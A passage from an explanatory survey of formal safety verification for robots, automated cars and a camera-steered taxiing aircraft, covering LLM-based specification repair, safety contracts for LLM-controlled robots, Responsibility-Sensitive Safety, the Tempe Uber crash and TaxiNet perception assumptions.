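Meng and colleagues tested 12 violations, three in each of four workspaces:

- the factory, where a cone blocks the way, the cup changes, or a stone moves;
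- a larger version of the factory with the same violations;
- an apartment where a robot does laundry, and where a box blocks its path, it fails to pick up a piece of clothing, or a folding table breaks;
- a hospital patrolled by a group of robots, where some enter the wrong area or a patient turns up unexpectedly in one of two places.

The researchers ran INPROVF three times on each violation, using OpenAI's o1-preview as the language model. They compared it with two reduced versions and with their earlier method, which modifies existing skills using only formal methods.

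| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| INPROVF | 97.22% of runs succeeded (35 of 36) |
| Without feedback from the check | 72.22% (26 of 36) |
| Without the English descriptions | 55.56% (20 of 36) |
| Earlier formal method | no success within 3,000 seconds in the three larger workspaces |

In the small factory, the earlier method took 144 seconds on average and INPROVF took 92. In the larger one, the team let the earlier method continue on the cup problem without a time limit, and it ran out of memory after more than five hours. Meng and colleagues caution that comparing the times may be unfair, since the language model runs on powerful graphics processors while the earlier method runs unoptimized code on an ordinary processor. They also acknowledge that 12 violations are a limited test.

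This kind of repair suits robots that can stop safely first, such as the robot with the cup, which can wait 92 seconds. The car approaching a lorry in the cruise control experiment could not have waited that long.

A successful check means that a controller exists that satisfies the revised specification using the new skills, assuming the description of each skill is true. If the language model proposes driving from one area to another, the check verifies that the areas are permitted and that the move helps with the task, but it relies on the model of the workspace to determine whether the robot fits through the gap. Meng and colleagues state that the guarantees of synthesis assume that the abstraction matches the physical world.

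The relaxed assumption is also only slightly weaker than the one that failed, because it allows for the event the robot has observed but not necessarily for related ones. If the cup leaks, it may soon become empty somewhere else, and the robot will need another repair. INPROVF repairs only violations of step rules, which the robot can observe, so it does not deal with failed recurring assumptions, such as when a door never opens. Since the check tests only whether the specification is realizable, it could in principle accept a skill that lets the robot win by making some other assumption false, and Meng and colleagues do not describe a test for that.

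### Safety contracts for robots controlled by language models

INPROVF starts from a formal task that somebody has written. Many newer robots instead receive a command in ordinary language, which a language model turns into a plan. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) proposes SafeGate, a system that checks the command first and then generates rules for carrying it out.

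A language model receives the command, a description of the scene, what is known about the user, and a list of the robot's capabilities. It identifies physical, psychological and operational hazards and dangerous consequences, such as leaving an object where somebody could trip over it. It also lists missing information that could affect the decision. A second component matches each hazard to a template that people wrote in advance, using ISO 13482, the safety standard for personal care robots.

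Fixed rules then make the decision. SafeGate rejects a command if a severe hazard cannot be prevented. It asks the user if critical information is missing, or if a hazard matches no template. Otherwise it authorizes the command and combines the templates into a Task Safety Contract, which has three parts:

- invariants, which must hold at every moment;
- guards, which must hold before a particular action;
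- abort conditions, which stop the robot immediately.

Before the robot moves, a verifier calculates the situation after each action in the plan and checks it against the contract. During execution, a monitor checks the guards and abort conditions before each action, and the invariants and abort conditions after it. If the monitor stops the robot, it rejects all further actions.

Obi and colleagues used 230 commands to test the decision to accept or refuse. SafeGate and two earlier systems, SELP and RoboGuard, all used GPT-4o as their language model. The two earlier systems check plans or commands against rules.

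| System | Safe commands accepted | Unsafe commands accepted |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o alone | 51.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 12.0% | 0% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26.0% |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39.0% |

The comparison with GPT-4o alone is the most informative, because the same language model accepted far more safe commands within SafeGate. Less reassuringly, SafeGate asked for clarification on only 28.3 per cent of ambiguous commands, compared with 91.3 per cent for GPT-4o alone.

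In a simulated home, SafeGate also blocked all 30 hazardous commands, while RoboGuard authorized 28. But a system that refused every command would have done as well as SafeGate in this second test.

We have good evidence that SafeGate can filter commands, but very little about how often its contracts prevent accidents. The test with 230 commands covered only the stages before a contract exists, and in the simulation SafeGate blocked every command before the robot could act. Obi and colleagues also tried the contracts on a real robot and describe them as useful, but they report no figures.

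A contract resembles the robot's half of a GR(1) specification, and a description of the scene replaces the environment's half. Suppose the contract for a robot carrying hot coffee forbids it to come within a metre of a child. If the description omits a child behind the sofa, the language model is less likely to identify the hazard, the verifier calculates distances only to the people in the description, and the plan passes. SafeGate can ask about information it identifies as missing, such as the user's age, but nothing prompts it to ask about a child that no sensor has detected.

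The verifier also calculates only one sequence of situations for each plan, so it assumes that every action has its expected effect and that nobody else moves anything. This leaves out much of what can happen in a home. The monitor compensates for some of this by using a current snapshot of the scene before and after each action. But if the child comes out from behind the sofa while the robot is crossing the room, the next scheduled check comes only after the robot has finished crossing.

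## Automated cars and the behaviour of other road users

A factory can train its staff to keep clear of a robot, but an automated car shares the road with strangers, some of whom can hit it whatever it does. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) describes an automated car on a motorway, surrounded by other cars. If one of them swerves into it, the automated car cannot avoid the collision, and the only way to rule out such situations is to keep the car parked.

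Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, a driving-technology company, therefore aim for a weaker guarantee. Under their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), an automated car may be involved in accidents but should never cause one. The model is a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others.

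"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" calls for a proof of safety because test drives can't supply enough evidence. It estimates that human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours, and that the public would expect a machine to be a thousand times safer. Showing this from driving data would take about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles, and engineers would have to collect the data again after every change to the planning software.

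### From five rules to a proof

RSS formalizes five common-sense rules:

1. Do not hit anyone from behind.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Treat right of way as something others give you, not something you take.
4. Be careful where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

The model defines a safe distance along the lane and another across it. A situation is dangerous only if both distances are too short. Each car must then make what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a "proper response". If one car was following the other, the one behind must brake. If they were side by side, both must stop moving towards each other.

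The proof is by induction. A car starts driving only when the situation is not dangerous. When a situation first becomes dangerous, the distance is just long enough for the proper response to prevent a collision, and the response continues until the danger is over or the car has stopped. The same reasoning applies to every later dangerous situation. The argument also holds in heavy traffic, because a car can calculate its response to each neighbour separately and then follow the strictest. If all road users respond properly, there are no collisions, a result that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call "utopia".

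The agent in this proof is the planning software. The environment includes the road, everyone else on it, and the car's own sensors and brakes.

### The safe following distance

Suppose a car at speed v_r follows another at speed v_f. In the worst case that RSS considers, the car ahead suddenly brakes at b_max, the hardest it is assumed to brake. The car behind accelerates at a for the ρ seconds it needs to react, then brakes at b_min, the least braking it can rely on.

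- While reacting, the car behind covers v_r·ρ + ½aρ², and its speed rises to v_r + aρ.
- While braking, it covers (v_r + aρ)²/2b_min.
- The car ahead covers v_f²/2b_max before it stops.

The gap has to make up the difference:

d = v_r·ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/2b_min − v_f²/2b_max,

or zero if the result is negative.

Suppose one car follows another, both at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The car behind may accelerate at up to 3 m/s² during a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. It travels up to 15.4 metres before braking and 124 metres while braking, or about 139 metres in total. How much of that distance it needs as a gap depends on what the car ahead does.

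| Hardest braking assumed of the car ahead | Its stopping distance | Safe gap |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 56 m | 83 m |
| 10 m/s² | 45 m | 94 m |
| It stops dead | 0 m | 139 m |

Suppose engineers assume that the car ahead can brake at no more than 8 m/s², but its better tyres let it brake at 10 m/s². It stops in 11 metres less than they assumed, and a car following at the minimum distance could hit it at 9.5 m/s, or 34 km/h. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not hold in such a case.

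*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X, the theorem prover that Mitsch and colleagues used for the ground robot, to prove the rule for following another car. It also translates the verified model into Python, preserving the proof, so that developers can run the code in simulation and measure how well the simulation agrees with the model.

In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) modelled the formula and found that it can set too short a minimum gap. It compares only the positions where the two vehicles stop, which is enough if the one behind has the weaker brakes, as the original proof assumes. Suppose instead that a car that can brake at 8 m/s² follows a lorry that can brake at only 4 m/s², with both travelling at 30 m/s and the other values unchanged. The car needs far less road to stop, so the formula gives a minimum gap of zero. But the car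 is still accelerating when the lorry begins to slow down, and it gets 2.4 metres closer before their speeds are equal again. If the gap was shorter than that, they collide. Koopman and colleagues add a second calculation for such cases.

### Choosing what is reasonable

An automated car could not drive if it assumed the worst about everything. At motorway speed, it would have to stay 139 metres behind the car in front. At a junction beside a tall building, it could never pull out, because it would have to expect a hidden vehicle travelling at any speed. It would also have to treat everyone on the pavement as about to jump into the road. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that human drivers could not drive under these assumptions either.

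RSS instead classes certain behaviour as unreasonable and lets the car assume that it won't happen:

- Braking: the car ahead brakes no harder than b_max.
- Turning: other cars accelerate sideways by no more than a fixed amount. In places without lanes, such as car parks, the curve that a car is driving changes only at a limited rate.
- Hidden vehicles: they approach no faster than a limit that depends on the place and on who has priority.
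- Hidden obstacles: the driver ahead keeps a safe distance from whatever is in front of them.
- Pedestrians: on a residential street, they have priority, and a car must be able to stop at least 50 centimetres from somebody standing there. If they are waiting at a red light, the car may assume that they stay on the pavement. It may also assume that nobody jumps out from behind a parked car.

When a pedestrian steps out against a red light, the car must still brake. But at 50 km/h, with the reaction time and braking used above, it may need 37 metres to stop. If the pedestrian was closer than that and the car hits them, the car is not responsible under RSS.

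The assumption about hidden obstacles can even lead to a collision in which nobody involved is responsible under RSS. Suppose the car ahead swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle. The automated car behind has kept the right distance from a moving car, but it can't stop in time to avoid the stationary one. It isn't responsible, because it was entitled to assume that the driver ahead was being careful. That driver was careless but wasn't involved in the collision.

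The IEEE, an engineering association, has turned this approach into a standard, IEEE 2846-2022. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) introduces the problem with the example of a person beside the road. A car could assume that the person might jump in front of it at any moment, or it could consider only what experience makes "reasonably foreseeable". For a set of driving scenarios, the standard lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that every developer's safety model must consider, whether or not the model is based on RSS.

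Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) define scenarios, work out which quantities describe the other road users' motion, judge which of these matter for safety, and state each assumption as a limit on one of them. A companion document, IEEE 3321 (IEEE, 2024), covers how to find suitable values, update them while a scenario unfolds, and validate them. The IEEE working group states that complying with it does not guarantee that the overall system is safe.

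### Social norms, brakes and sensors

*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) translates RSS into a logic of obligations and permissions, and describes the line between assertive and aggressive driving as "fundamentally social" because it depends on what a particular society accepts. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues would probably agree, since they write that norms of careful driving change over time and become clearer through court cases, and they want regulators to set the values. Leaving the values to regulators answers the objection as far as blame is concerned, and people can at least argue about a published number. But setting b_max at 8 m/s² determines who is responsible for a crash without affecting how hard the car ahead actually brakes.

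The safe gap depends on how hard both cars can brake, and Koopman and colleagues list many reasons why an automated car cannot know this. The owner of the car ahead may have fitted better brakes or tyres, and the strength of the driver's leg also affects braking. Most vehicles are not designed to brake at more than 1 g (about 9.8 m/s²), but some on public roads probably can. The automated car's own brakes may be hot, wet or worn. A downhill slope reduces its braking, and so does a bend, because the tyres use part of their grip to turn. If the road is so slippery that the automated car can rely on only 2 m/s², while the car ahead can still brake at 8 m/s², the safe gap in the example grows from 83 to 207 metres.

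Koopman and colleagues, one of whom worked at Mobileye's owner Intel, propose dividing the conditions in which a car operates into many small regions, such as flat dry roads and icy hills. Each region has strict limits and its own proof, so the only remaining uncertainty is whether the car has selected the right region. This lets the car follow more closely on dry roads without giving up the proof, but it has to recognize ice, which can begin halfway through an emergency stop. Koopman and colleagues describe conditions that change during hard braking as especially challenging.

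The proof also assumes that the car perceives the road correctly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues name four kinds of error: the sensing system can miss an object, detect one that isn't there, measure it inaccurately or misinterpret what it is. Even a small measurement error can matter. If a stationary vehicle is 150 metres ahead, an error of 5 metres in its measured position is only about 3 per cent of the distance, but it can make a vehicle in the car's lane appear to be at the side of the road, or the reverse. A car travelling at 30 m/s must start braking at once if the vehicle is in its lane.

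One proposed safeguard is redundancy, which means that at least two independent systems, such as cameras and radar, should be able to detect every object. If each fails in one hour out of 30,000, and the failures are unrelated, both fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. Engineers can check a rate of one in 30,000 against recorded data, but not a rate of one in a billion. The calculation doesn't hold if the failures are related. Heavy snow can affect cameras and lasers together, and so can a kind of object that the software's designers didn't anticipate.

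### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The crash shows what can happen when software does not account for something that people do. It did not refute any proof, because Uber had not formally verified its driving system.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), uses the car's data to reconstruct how the software represented the pedestrian as the car approached her at about 45 mph (72 km/h).

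| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none, not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and unknown object | switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
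| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The sensors detected her throughout, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It predicted an object's path from the object's earlier positions and a typical goal for its class. A vehicle's goal, for instance, was to continue along its lane. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that she was walking across the road.

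The software assigned no goal to pedestrians who were not at a crossing. It could predict that they would cross only from their movement, and only while it continuously classified them as pedestrians. According to the NTSB, the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Its environment model contained objects that stood still or moved along the lane, but the woman was crossing the lane.

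The car had enough room to stop 3.9 seconds before the impact, when it was about 74 metres away. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and limited how quickly it could build up, but the car could still have stopped in about 42 metres.

When the software detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had designed this delay to prevent violent manoeuvres after false alarms. The software was supposed to check the hazard during the delay while the human operator took over, but the operator received no warning when it began. By the end of the delay, the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision. In that case, the system was designed to sound an alarm and slow the car gradually instead of braking fully. The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

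The design therefore also assumed that the operator was watching the road. She was looking down towards her phone until about a second before the impact. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's inadequate safety culture as the source of several contributing factors. It described such distraction as a typical effect of automation, so Uber had reason to expect it. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo builds into the car.

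Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes. The company told investigators that the revised system would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact, as Fortune (2019) reported.

### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

In December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off many of its traffic lights. Unlike the software in Tempe, Waymo's robotaxis had a rule for this. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation before they proceed. During the power cut, so many cars requested it at once that a backlog formed and some answers came late. The waiting cars added to the congestion. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) describes robotaxis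 that simply stopped.

The people who answer these requests are part of the environment too. Waymo says the procedure had worked in smaller power cuts, when requests were presumably few enough to answer promptly. It gives no figures for requests or staff, but even a small excess of requests creates a growing queue. If the staff can answer ten requests a minute and twelve arrive, 120 cars are waiting after an hour, and the last of them will wait another 12 minutes.

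Waymo reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that Saturday, but does not say how many got stuck. A proof that covered only collisions would not have revealed that cars could get stuck, even though a stationary car can block an ambulance. The company eventually paused its service and told the cars to pull over. It has since begun sending them information about regional power cuts so that they can proceed more decisively. Philip Koopman, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), wants regulators to demand proof that the cars could also cope with an earthquake.

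### Provable safety "modulo assumptions"

David Manheim (2024), in *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers automated cars as a counterexample to the common criticism that formal proofs can't work for machines in the physical world. He would build the guarantee in layers. The bottom layer is a verified operating-system kernel, which rules out certain software faults. The next is a set of sensors with measured failure rates, and the top layer is the rules of RSS. A neural network may do the driving, but simple verified code blocks any command that would break the rules, much as Fulton and Platzer's monitors restrict a program that is still learning.

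The first version of the post claimed that cars obeying these rules would have accidents only if their sensors were wrong. One critic, whom Manheim calls Oliver, objected that a road could be more slippery than the car estimates, or that the software could misread the layout of a junction. He wrote that the proof holds in a "toy world" and that carrying it over to the real one is the central difficulty. He also complained that RSS does not mention pedestrians. The RSS paper does discuss them, but he was right that it expects them to follow rules that real pedestrians break.

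Manheim changed "have accidents" to "cause accidents" and added conditions, including that pedestrians do not jump out where there is no crossing and that nobody else does anything illegal. He defended this narrower claim by arguing that we call human drivers safe if they drive responsibly, even though someone else might still crash into them, and that a system that could prevent every accident would have to control everybody. Another commenter replied that the cause of an accident is hard to determine. If a car slides on ice, for example, the cause may be that the city did not salt the road.

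Another doubt was that the code that checks the neural network's commands might have to be either so strict that the car could hardly drive or so lenient that nobody could prove the permitted commands safe. Manheim answered that most of the rules reduce to simple checks of speed and distance, but conceded that evasive manoeuvres are harder. Manheim's answer seems right for following another car, where the check is a single formula.

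Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, raised the more fundamental objection. Standard safety engineering copes well with known hazards, but a car also meets toddlers, kangaroos and people riding new kinds of vehicle. To be cautious at the right moments, it would have to recognize whenever something lies outside its experience, and he believes nobody can guarantee that. "Safety in an open world cannot be proved", he concluded. He suggested calling the field "provable safety modulo assumptions", where "modulo" means "apart from", and measuring progress by how far researchers can reduce the assumptions. Manheim agreed with the general point and added the phrase to his title, though he thought the objection did not affect his narrow claim.

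By Dietterich's measure, some of Manheim's conditions are still very large. The woman in Tempe was breaking Arizona law by crossing where she did. If the guarantee requires that nobody else does anything illegal, taken literally it would not have covered her, although the sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. RSS itself assumes less, because it requires a car to brake even for a pedestrian without priority if she enters the road far enough away. At the test car's speed, with the values used for the following distance, far enough means about 68 metres. The car was still 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before it hit her, so RSS would have required it to brake, but only if its software had recognized somebody walking into its lane.

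## An aircraft that steers by camera

The failure in Tempe was in how the software interpreted its sensor data. Most of the proofs so far start after that interpretation, from a percept such as "safe" or a measured distance. They would leave out much of Boeing's experimental system for keeping aircraft on the centre line of airport taxiways, which steers by a neural network's interpretation of camera images.

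The network, TaxiNet, estimates two numbers from each picture of the taxiway. The cross-track error is the aircraft's distance from the centre line in metres, and the heading error is the angle between the aircraft and the line. A controller computes a steering command from these estimates, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes the next picture. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) analyse this loop with Boeing in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*. They check two requirements. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line, because beyond that it leaves the taxiway, and it must never turn more than 35 degrees away from the line, because it would then be hard to manoeuvre.

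### Why perception becomes an assumption

The controller has only a few rules, so a model checker can handle it easily. But to check the whole loop, the checker would also need a description of every picture the camera might take from each position. A single position can produce countless pictures, depending on the light, the weather, skid marks on the ground and faults in the camera. Each picture has 360 by 200 pixels in three colours, or 216,000 numbers. Nobody knows how to write a formula that is true of exactly those pictures that show a centre line 2 metres to the left, though Boeing could use such a formula instead of a network if it existed.

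The network is also hard to verify. Its designers trained it on examples, so there is no specification to check it against, and small changes in an image can cause large changes in its output. Tools that prove properties of neural networks work only for networks of modest size.

As with the drone's perception software, engineers therefore treat the camera and the network as part of the environment and make an assumption about their estimates. The TaxiNet studies do this in two ways. One is to measure how often the estimates are wrong and calculate the resulting risk. The other is to work out which wrong estimates the aircraft can tolerate.

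### A table of errors in place of the camera

Păsăreanu and colleagues replace the camera and the network with a table of probabilities. They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 test images from Boeing for which the true position was known, and sorted headings into three classes and positions into five. The probability of an estimate ŝ when the true state is s is then

p(ŝ | s) = (images from state s that the network classifies as ŝ) / (all images from state s).

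For the heading, the counts give these probabilities:

| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| straight (7,035 images) | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| left (2,101 images) | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| right (1,972 images) | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

The network recognizes a left heading far better than a right one, perhaps because of where the camera sits.

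The table, the controller and a simple model of how the aircraft moves together form a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. The model checker PRISM then computes the probability that the aircraft reaches an error state within a given number of steps. This takes less than 0.1 seconds for 30 steps, because the table's size does not depend on the network's.

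The published probabilities are enough to trace a bad run by hand. Suppose the aircraft starts on the centre line, heading straight along it.

| Decision | True position and heading | Wrong command | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | centre, straight | turn right | 26.6% |
| 2 | right of centre, heading right | straight on | 19.9% |
| 3 | far right, heading right | straight on | 17.2% |

After the third command, the aircraft is off the taxiway. The probability of this sequence is the product of the three probabilities, about 0.9 per cent. Leaving on the left within three decisions is more than a hundred times less likely, because the network would almost always detect the left heading.

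The multiplication assumes that each error is independent of the one before. But two pictures taken moments apart look similar, and a skid mark that misleads the network once may well mislead it again. If the aircraft turns right twice in a row from the starting position, it exceeds 35 degrees. Under the model, the chance of this is 1 per cent, but it would be 27 per cent if the second command always repeated the first.

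The same doubt applies to a safeguard that Păsăreanu and colleagues add. From the network's internal values, they extracted rules that indicate when it is likely to be wrong. If a picture fails this check, the system takes another, and it aborts after ten failures in a row. About 82 per cent of the test images passed, and the network classified the heading correctly for 76 per cent of those, compared with 70 per cent without the check. The model gives a tiny probability of aborting. If failures were independent, ten pictures in a row would all fail about once in 30 million attempts, but pictures taken facing the same glare may fail every time.

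Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly assume that the test images are representative of what the camera will see and that the mix of conditions does not change over time. They leave relaxing these assumptions to future research.

Even representative images give only estimates of the network's error rates. The network did not classify any of the 2,101 images with a left heading as having a right heading, so the model gives this error a probability of zero. The true rate could still be about one in 700. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore also computed confidence intervals for the final result, but the tool could not analyze more than four steps within two hours, and even for four steps they had to leave out the errors that never occurred in the data.

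*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) makes the table itself conservative, using confidence intervals for the error rates and a statistical curve that lets the rates change gradually with the state of the system. If the models of control and motion are also conservative, the calculated risk is, with high probability, no lower than the real risk. The test case is an emergency braking system, including a version with a realistic object detector in the driving simulator CARLA.

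### Bright and dark taxiways

How representative the test images are matters a great deal. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) divided the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. The network classified the heading correctly in 91.25 per cent of the bright images but only 53.87 per cent of the dark ones.

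They built a separate table for each kind of light and calculated the risk of straying too far from the centre line over two periods of 20 steps each. They assumed that the aircraft had at least a 90 per cent chance of starting centred and straight, and gave the risk for the worst starting conditions consistent with that assumption.

| Light in the two periods | Highest probability of error |
|---|---|
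| bright, bright | 3.0% |
| bright, dark | 32.3% |
| dark, bright | 36.8% |
| dark, dark | 55.1% |
| one table for all images | 30.7% |

The last row comes from a single table like the one in the earlier study. That table describes an airport where the light can change at random with every picture. The result is ten times too high for an aircraft taxiing in daylight and much too low for one taxiing in the dark. Checking the calculation would not have revealed this, because the arithmetic is correct for the pooled images.

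Watson and colleagues can also bound the risk when nobody knows in which order the conditions will occur. Suppose the risk in each period is at most ε, whichever condition applies, as long as the aircraft starts the period reasonably well placed, and that an aircraft which gets through a period is again well placed for the next. The risk over k periods is then at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

With ε at 5 per cent and ten periods, this is 40 per cent. The bound holds for any order of the listed conditions, but an expert has to list them and supply images for each. The TaxiNet studies do not have the table needed for an airport with snow on the ground.

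Another approach keeps the network in the model and replaces only the camera. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) describes how, in 2022, Katz and colleagues trained a second network to generate taxiway images from the aircraft's position and two additional numbers that represent everything else that can vary. They divided the starting positions into 128 by 128 cells and applied verification tools to the two networks together. A proof of this kind covers every image the generator can produce. It is again an assumption that two numbers can represent all variation in light, weather and dirt, and one can test it only by comparing generated images with real ones or, as in this case, with images from a flight simulator.

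### The weakest assumption

The tables give a probability of failure. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues aim for a guarantee without probabilities in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*. They begin by assuming nothing about the network, so its estimates may be arbitrarily wrong. Software then works out which sequences of estimates would still keep the aircraft safe.

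Let M be the controller and the aircraft, P the safety property, and N any combination of camera and network. The weakest assumption A is the one for which

(M ∥ N ⊨ P) ⇔ (N ⊨ A),

where M ∥ N means that the two run together. Every network that satisfies A keeps the aircraft safe, and every network that violates A can lead it into an error. Any stronger assumption would reject some networks that are good enough.

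The algorithm has four steps:

1. It builds a model of all runs of the controller and the aircraft, with every possible estimate at each step, and marks the runs that end in an error.
2. It hides everything that the assumption may not mention, such as the aircraft's true position.
3. It merges runs that now look the same. If any one of them ends in an error, the merged run counts as an error too.
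4. It removes the errors. What remains is a state machine that accepts exactly the safe sequences of estimates.

In the simplest version, the aircraft can be left of centre, in the centre or right of centre, and can head left, straight or right. This gives nine possible estimates, and each of the three commands corresponds to three of them. The aircraft starts in the centre, heading straight. With the mirror images left out, the permitted estimates are:

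| True position and heading | Safe commands | Permitted estimates |
|---|---|---|
| centre, straight | any | 9 of 9 |
| centre, heading left | straight on, turn right | 6 of 9 |
| left of centre, straight | straight on, turn right | 6 of 9 |
| left of centre, heading left | turn right | 3 of 9 |

The network can therefore make many mistakes without endangering the aircraft, but it must be most accurate near the edge. As future work, Păsăreanu and colleagues propose using the table to test a network on labelled pictures, counting a wrong estimate as a failure only if it leads to an unsafe command. Testing on a finite set of pictures would not prove that the network always satisfies the assumption, and the researchers consider such a proof infeasible.

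Their main proposal is to check the assumption while the aircraft is taxiing. The true position is not available then, so they generate a second version that uses only estimates. This version is stricter, but it can serve as a monitor. It has 7 states, while the model of the controller and the aircraft has 99. With 101 positions instead of three, the monitor has 301 states and the model has 92,709, and the software generates the monitor in 82 seconds. The monitor acts earlier than the one in the cruise control experiment because it can reject a dangerous estimate before the controller responds to it.

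The monitor can detect a dangerous estimate without access to the aircraft's true position because it tracks position and heading by dead reckoning. Its seven states are the seven combinations of position and heading that the aircraft can safely reach. Starting from the known initial position, it determines which command each estimate will trigger and calculates where that command will take the aircraft. If this calculation were exact, the aircraft could taxi without a camera. In the model, each command moves the aircraft by exactly one position or one class of heading. If wind or a wet surface moves a real aircraft differently, the calculated position becomes wrong, and the monitor may accept an estimate that leads off the taxiway. The guarantee no longer depends on test images, but it depends more heavily on the model of motion and on the starting position. Information about the true position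 from other sensors, which Păsăreanu and colleagues mention as a possibility, would reduce this dependence.

They tested the monitor in PRISM, with estimates drawn from an error table based on the 11,108 images. The aircraft never violated either safety requirement, as expected, since the test used the same model of motion. They also calculated that, for both networks they tried, the probability of a violated assumption approaches 1 as the journey gets longer, though more slowly for the more accurate network. So on a long enough taxiway, the monitor will almost certainly have to stop the aircraft. Stopping there is safer than stopping a car on a motorway, but an airport would not accept frequent stops.

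### Deriving the environment from the robot

The weakest assumption is an example of a more general idea. *Introspective Environment Modeling* (Seshia, 2019) addresses situations in which engineers may not know what objects the robot will meet, let alone how they behave. It proposes analysing the robot's own program and sensors to derive the environments in which the robot works correctly. Seshia first described the idea in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, which he co-wrote.

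Given the robot, a model of its sensors and a requirement Φ, the task is to find an assumption Ψ such that the robot satisfies Ψ ⇒ Φ. The robot must be able to check Ψ quickly while it operates, and Ψ should fail well before Φ does, to leave time to react.

In Seshia's example, an automated car drives at 20 m/s past a line of slow cars in the next lane, any of which might pull out. It has a lidar, a laser scanner that measures the position and speed of each one, by assumption perfectly. Its braking distance is 40 metres, and only the two nearest cars, A and B, are within it. With lanes 3 metres wide and cars 2 metres wide, a car has to move 1 metre sideways to get in the way. Seshia concludes that the automated car is safe if, at each check,

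v_A < 1 m/s and v_B < 0.5 m/s,

where v is the sideways speed. The cars further ahead may do as they like. He allows 2 seconds for braking, but a car that brakes evenly from 20 m/s over 40 metres needs 4, so the limit for B is too high if B is near the end of that distance.

The derivation yields the 0.5 m/s from the car's brakes and the width of the lanes. It needs no information about how people drive, so it cannot show whether the drivers on a given road stay within that limit. A driver who takes four seconds to move over by one 3-metre lane averages 0.75 m/s, so an ordinary lane change by B would violate the assumption. Finding out how often this happens requires observing traffic. Similarly, the algorithm derived the TaxiNet monitor's permitted estimates without any pictures, but estimating how often the network would produce a forbidden output took 11,108 pictures.

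Seshia also describes an algorithm for robots that move between squares on a grid. It builds a graph of all the ways the environment can force a failure, then finds a set of moves that, if forbidden, would block every path to failure at least T steps in advance. It writes each forbidden move as a formula of the form □(a ⇒ ¬○b), or "if a holds now, b must not hold next". For a car that has to keep another car in view, with T set to 1, the algorithm found three such formulas about a third car that could block the view. If one of them is violated, the car hands control to its driver one step before it could lose sight of the car ahead.

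Seshia names three limits of the algorithm: it does not scale to large models, it needs a grid that makes sense for the real task, and its model of the sensors is very simple. He expects sensors to be easier to model than environments because there are far fewer types of sensor. This is plausible for lidar, which measures distances. But a camera model has to define which pictures are possible, and nobody could do that for TaxiNet.

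### Testing whether a new environment fits the model

If a derivation cannot tell which environment the robot will meet, data from that environment might. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, combine a safety calculation with a measure of how likely it is to apply in a new place. Their method has three steps:

1. Abstraction: they estimate the error probabilities of perception from data, but record each as an interval. With confidence 1 − α, the intervals contain the true values.
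2. Verification: a model checker assumes the worst values within the intervals and computes that the robot meets its requirement with probability at least 1 − β.
3. Validation: they collect data in the new environment, work out which error probabilities are plausible there, and calculate the probability 1 − γ that these lie inside the intervals.

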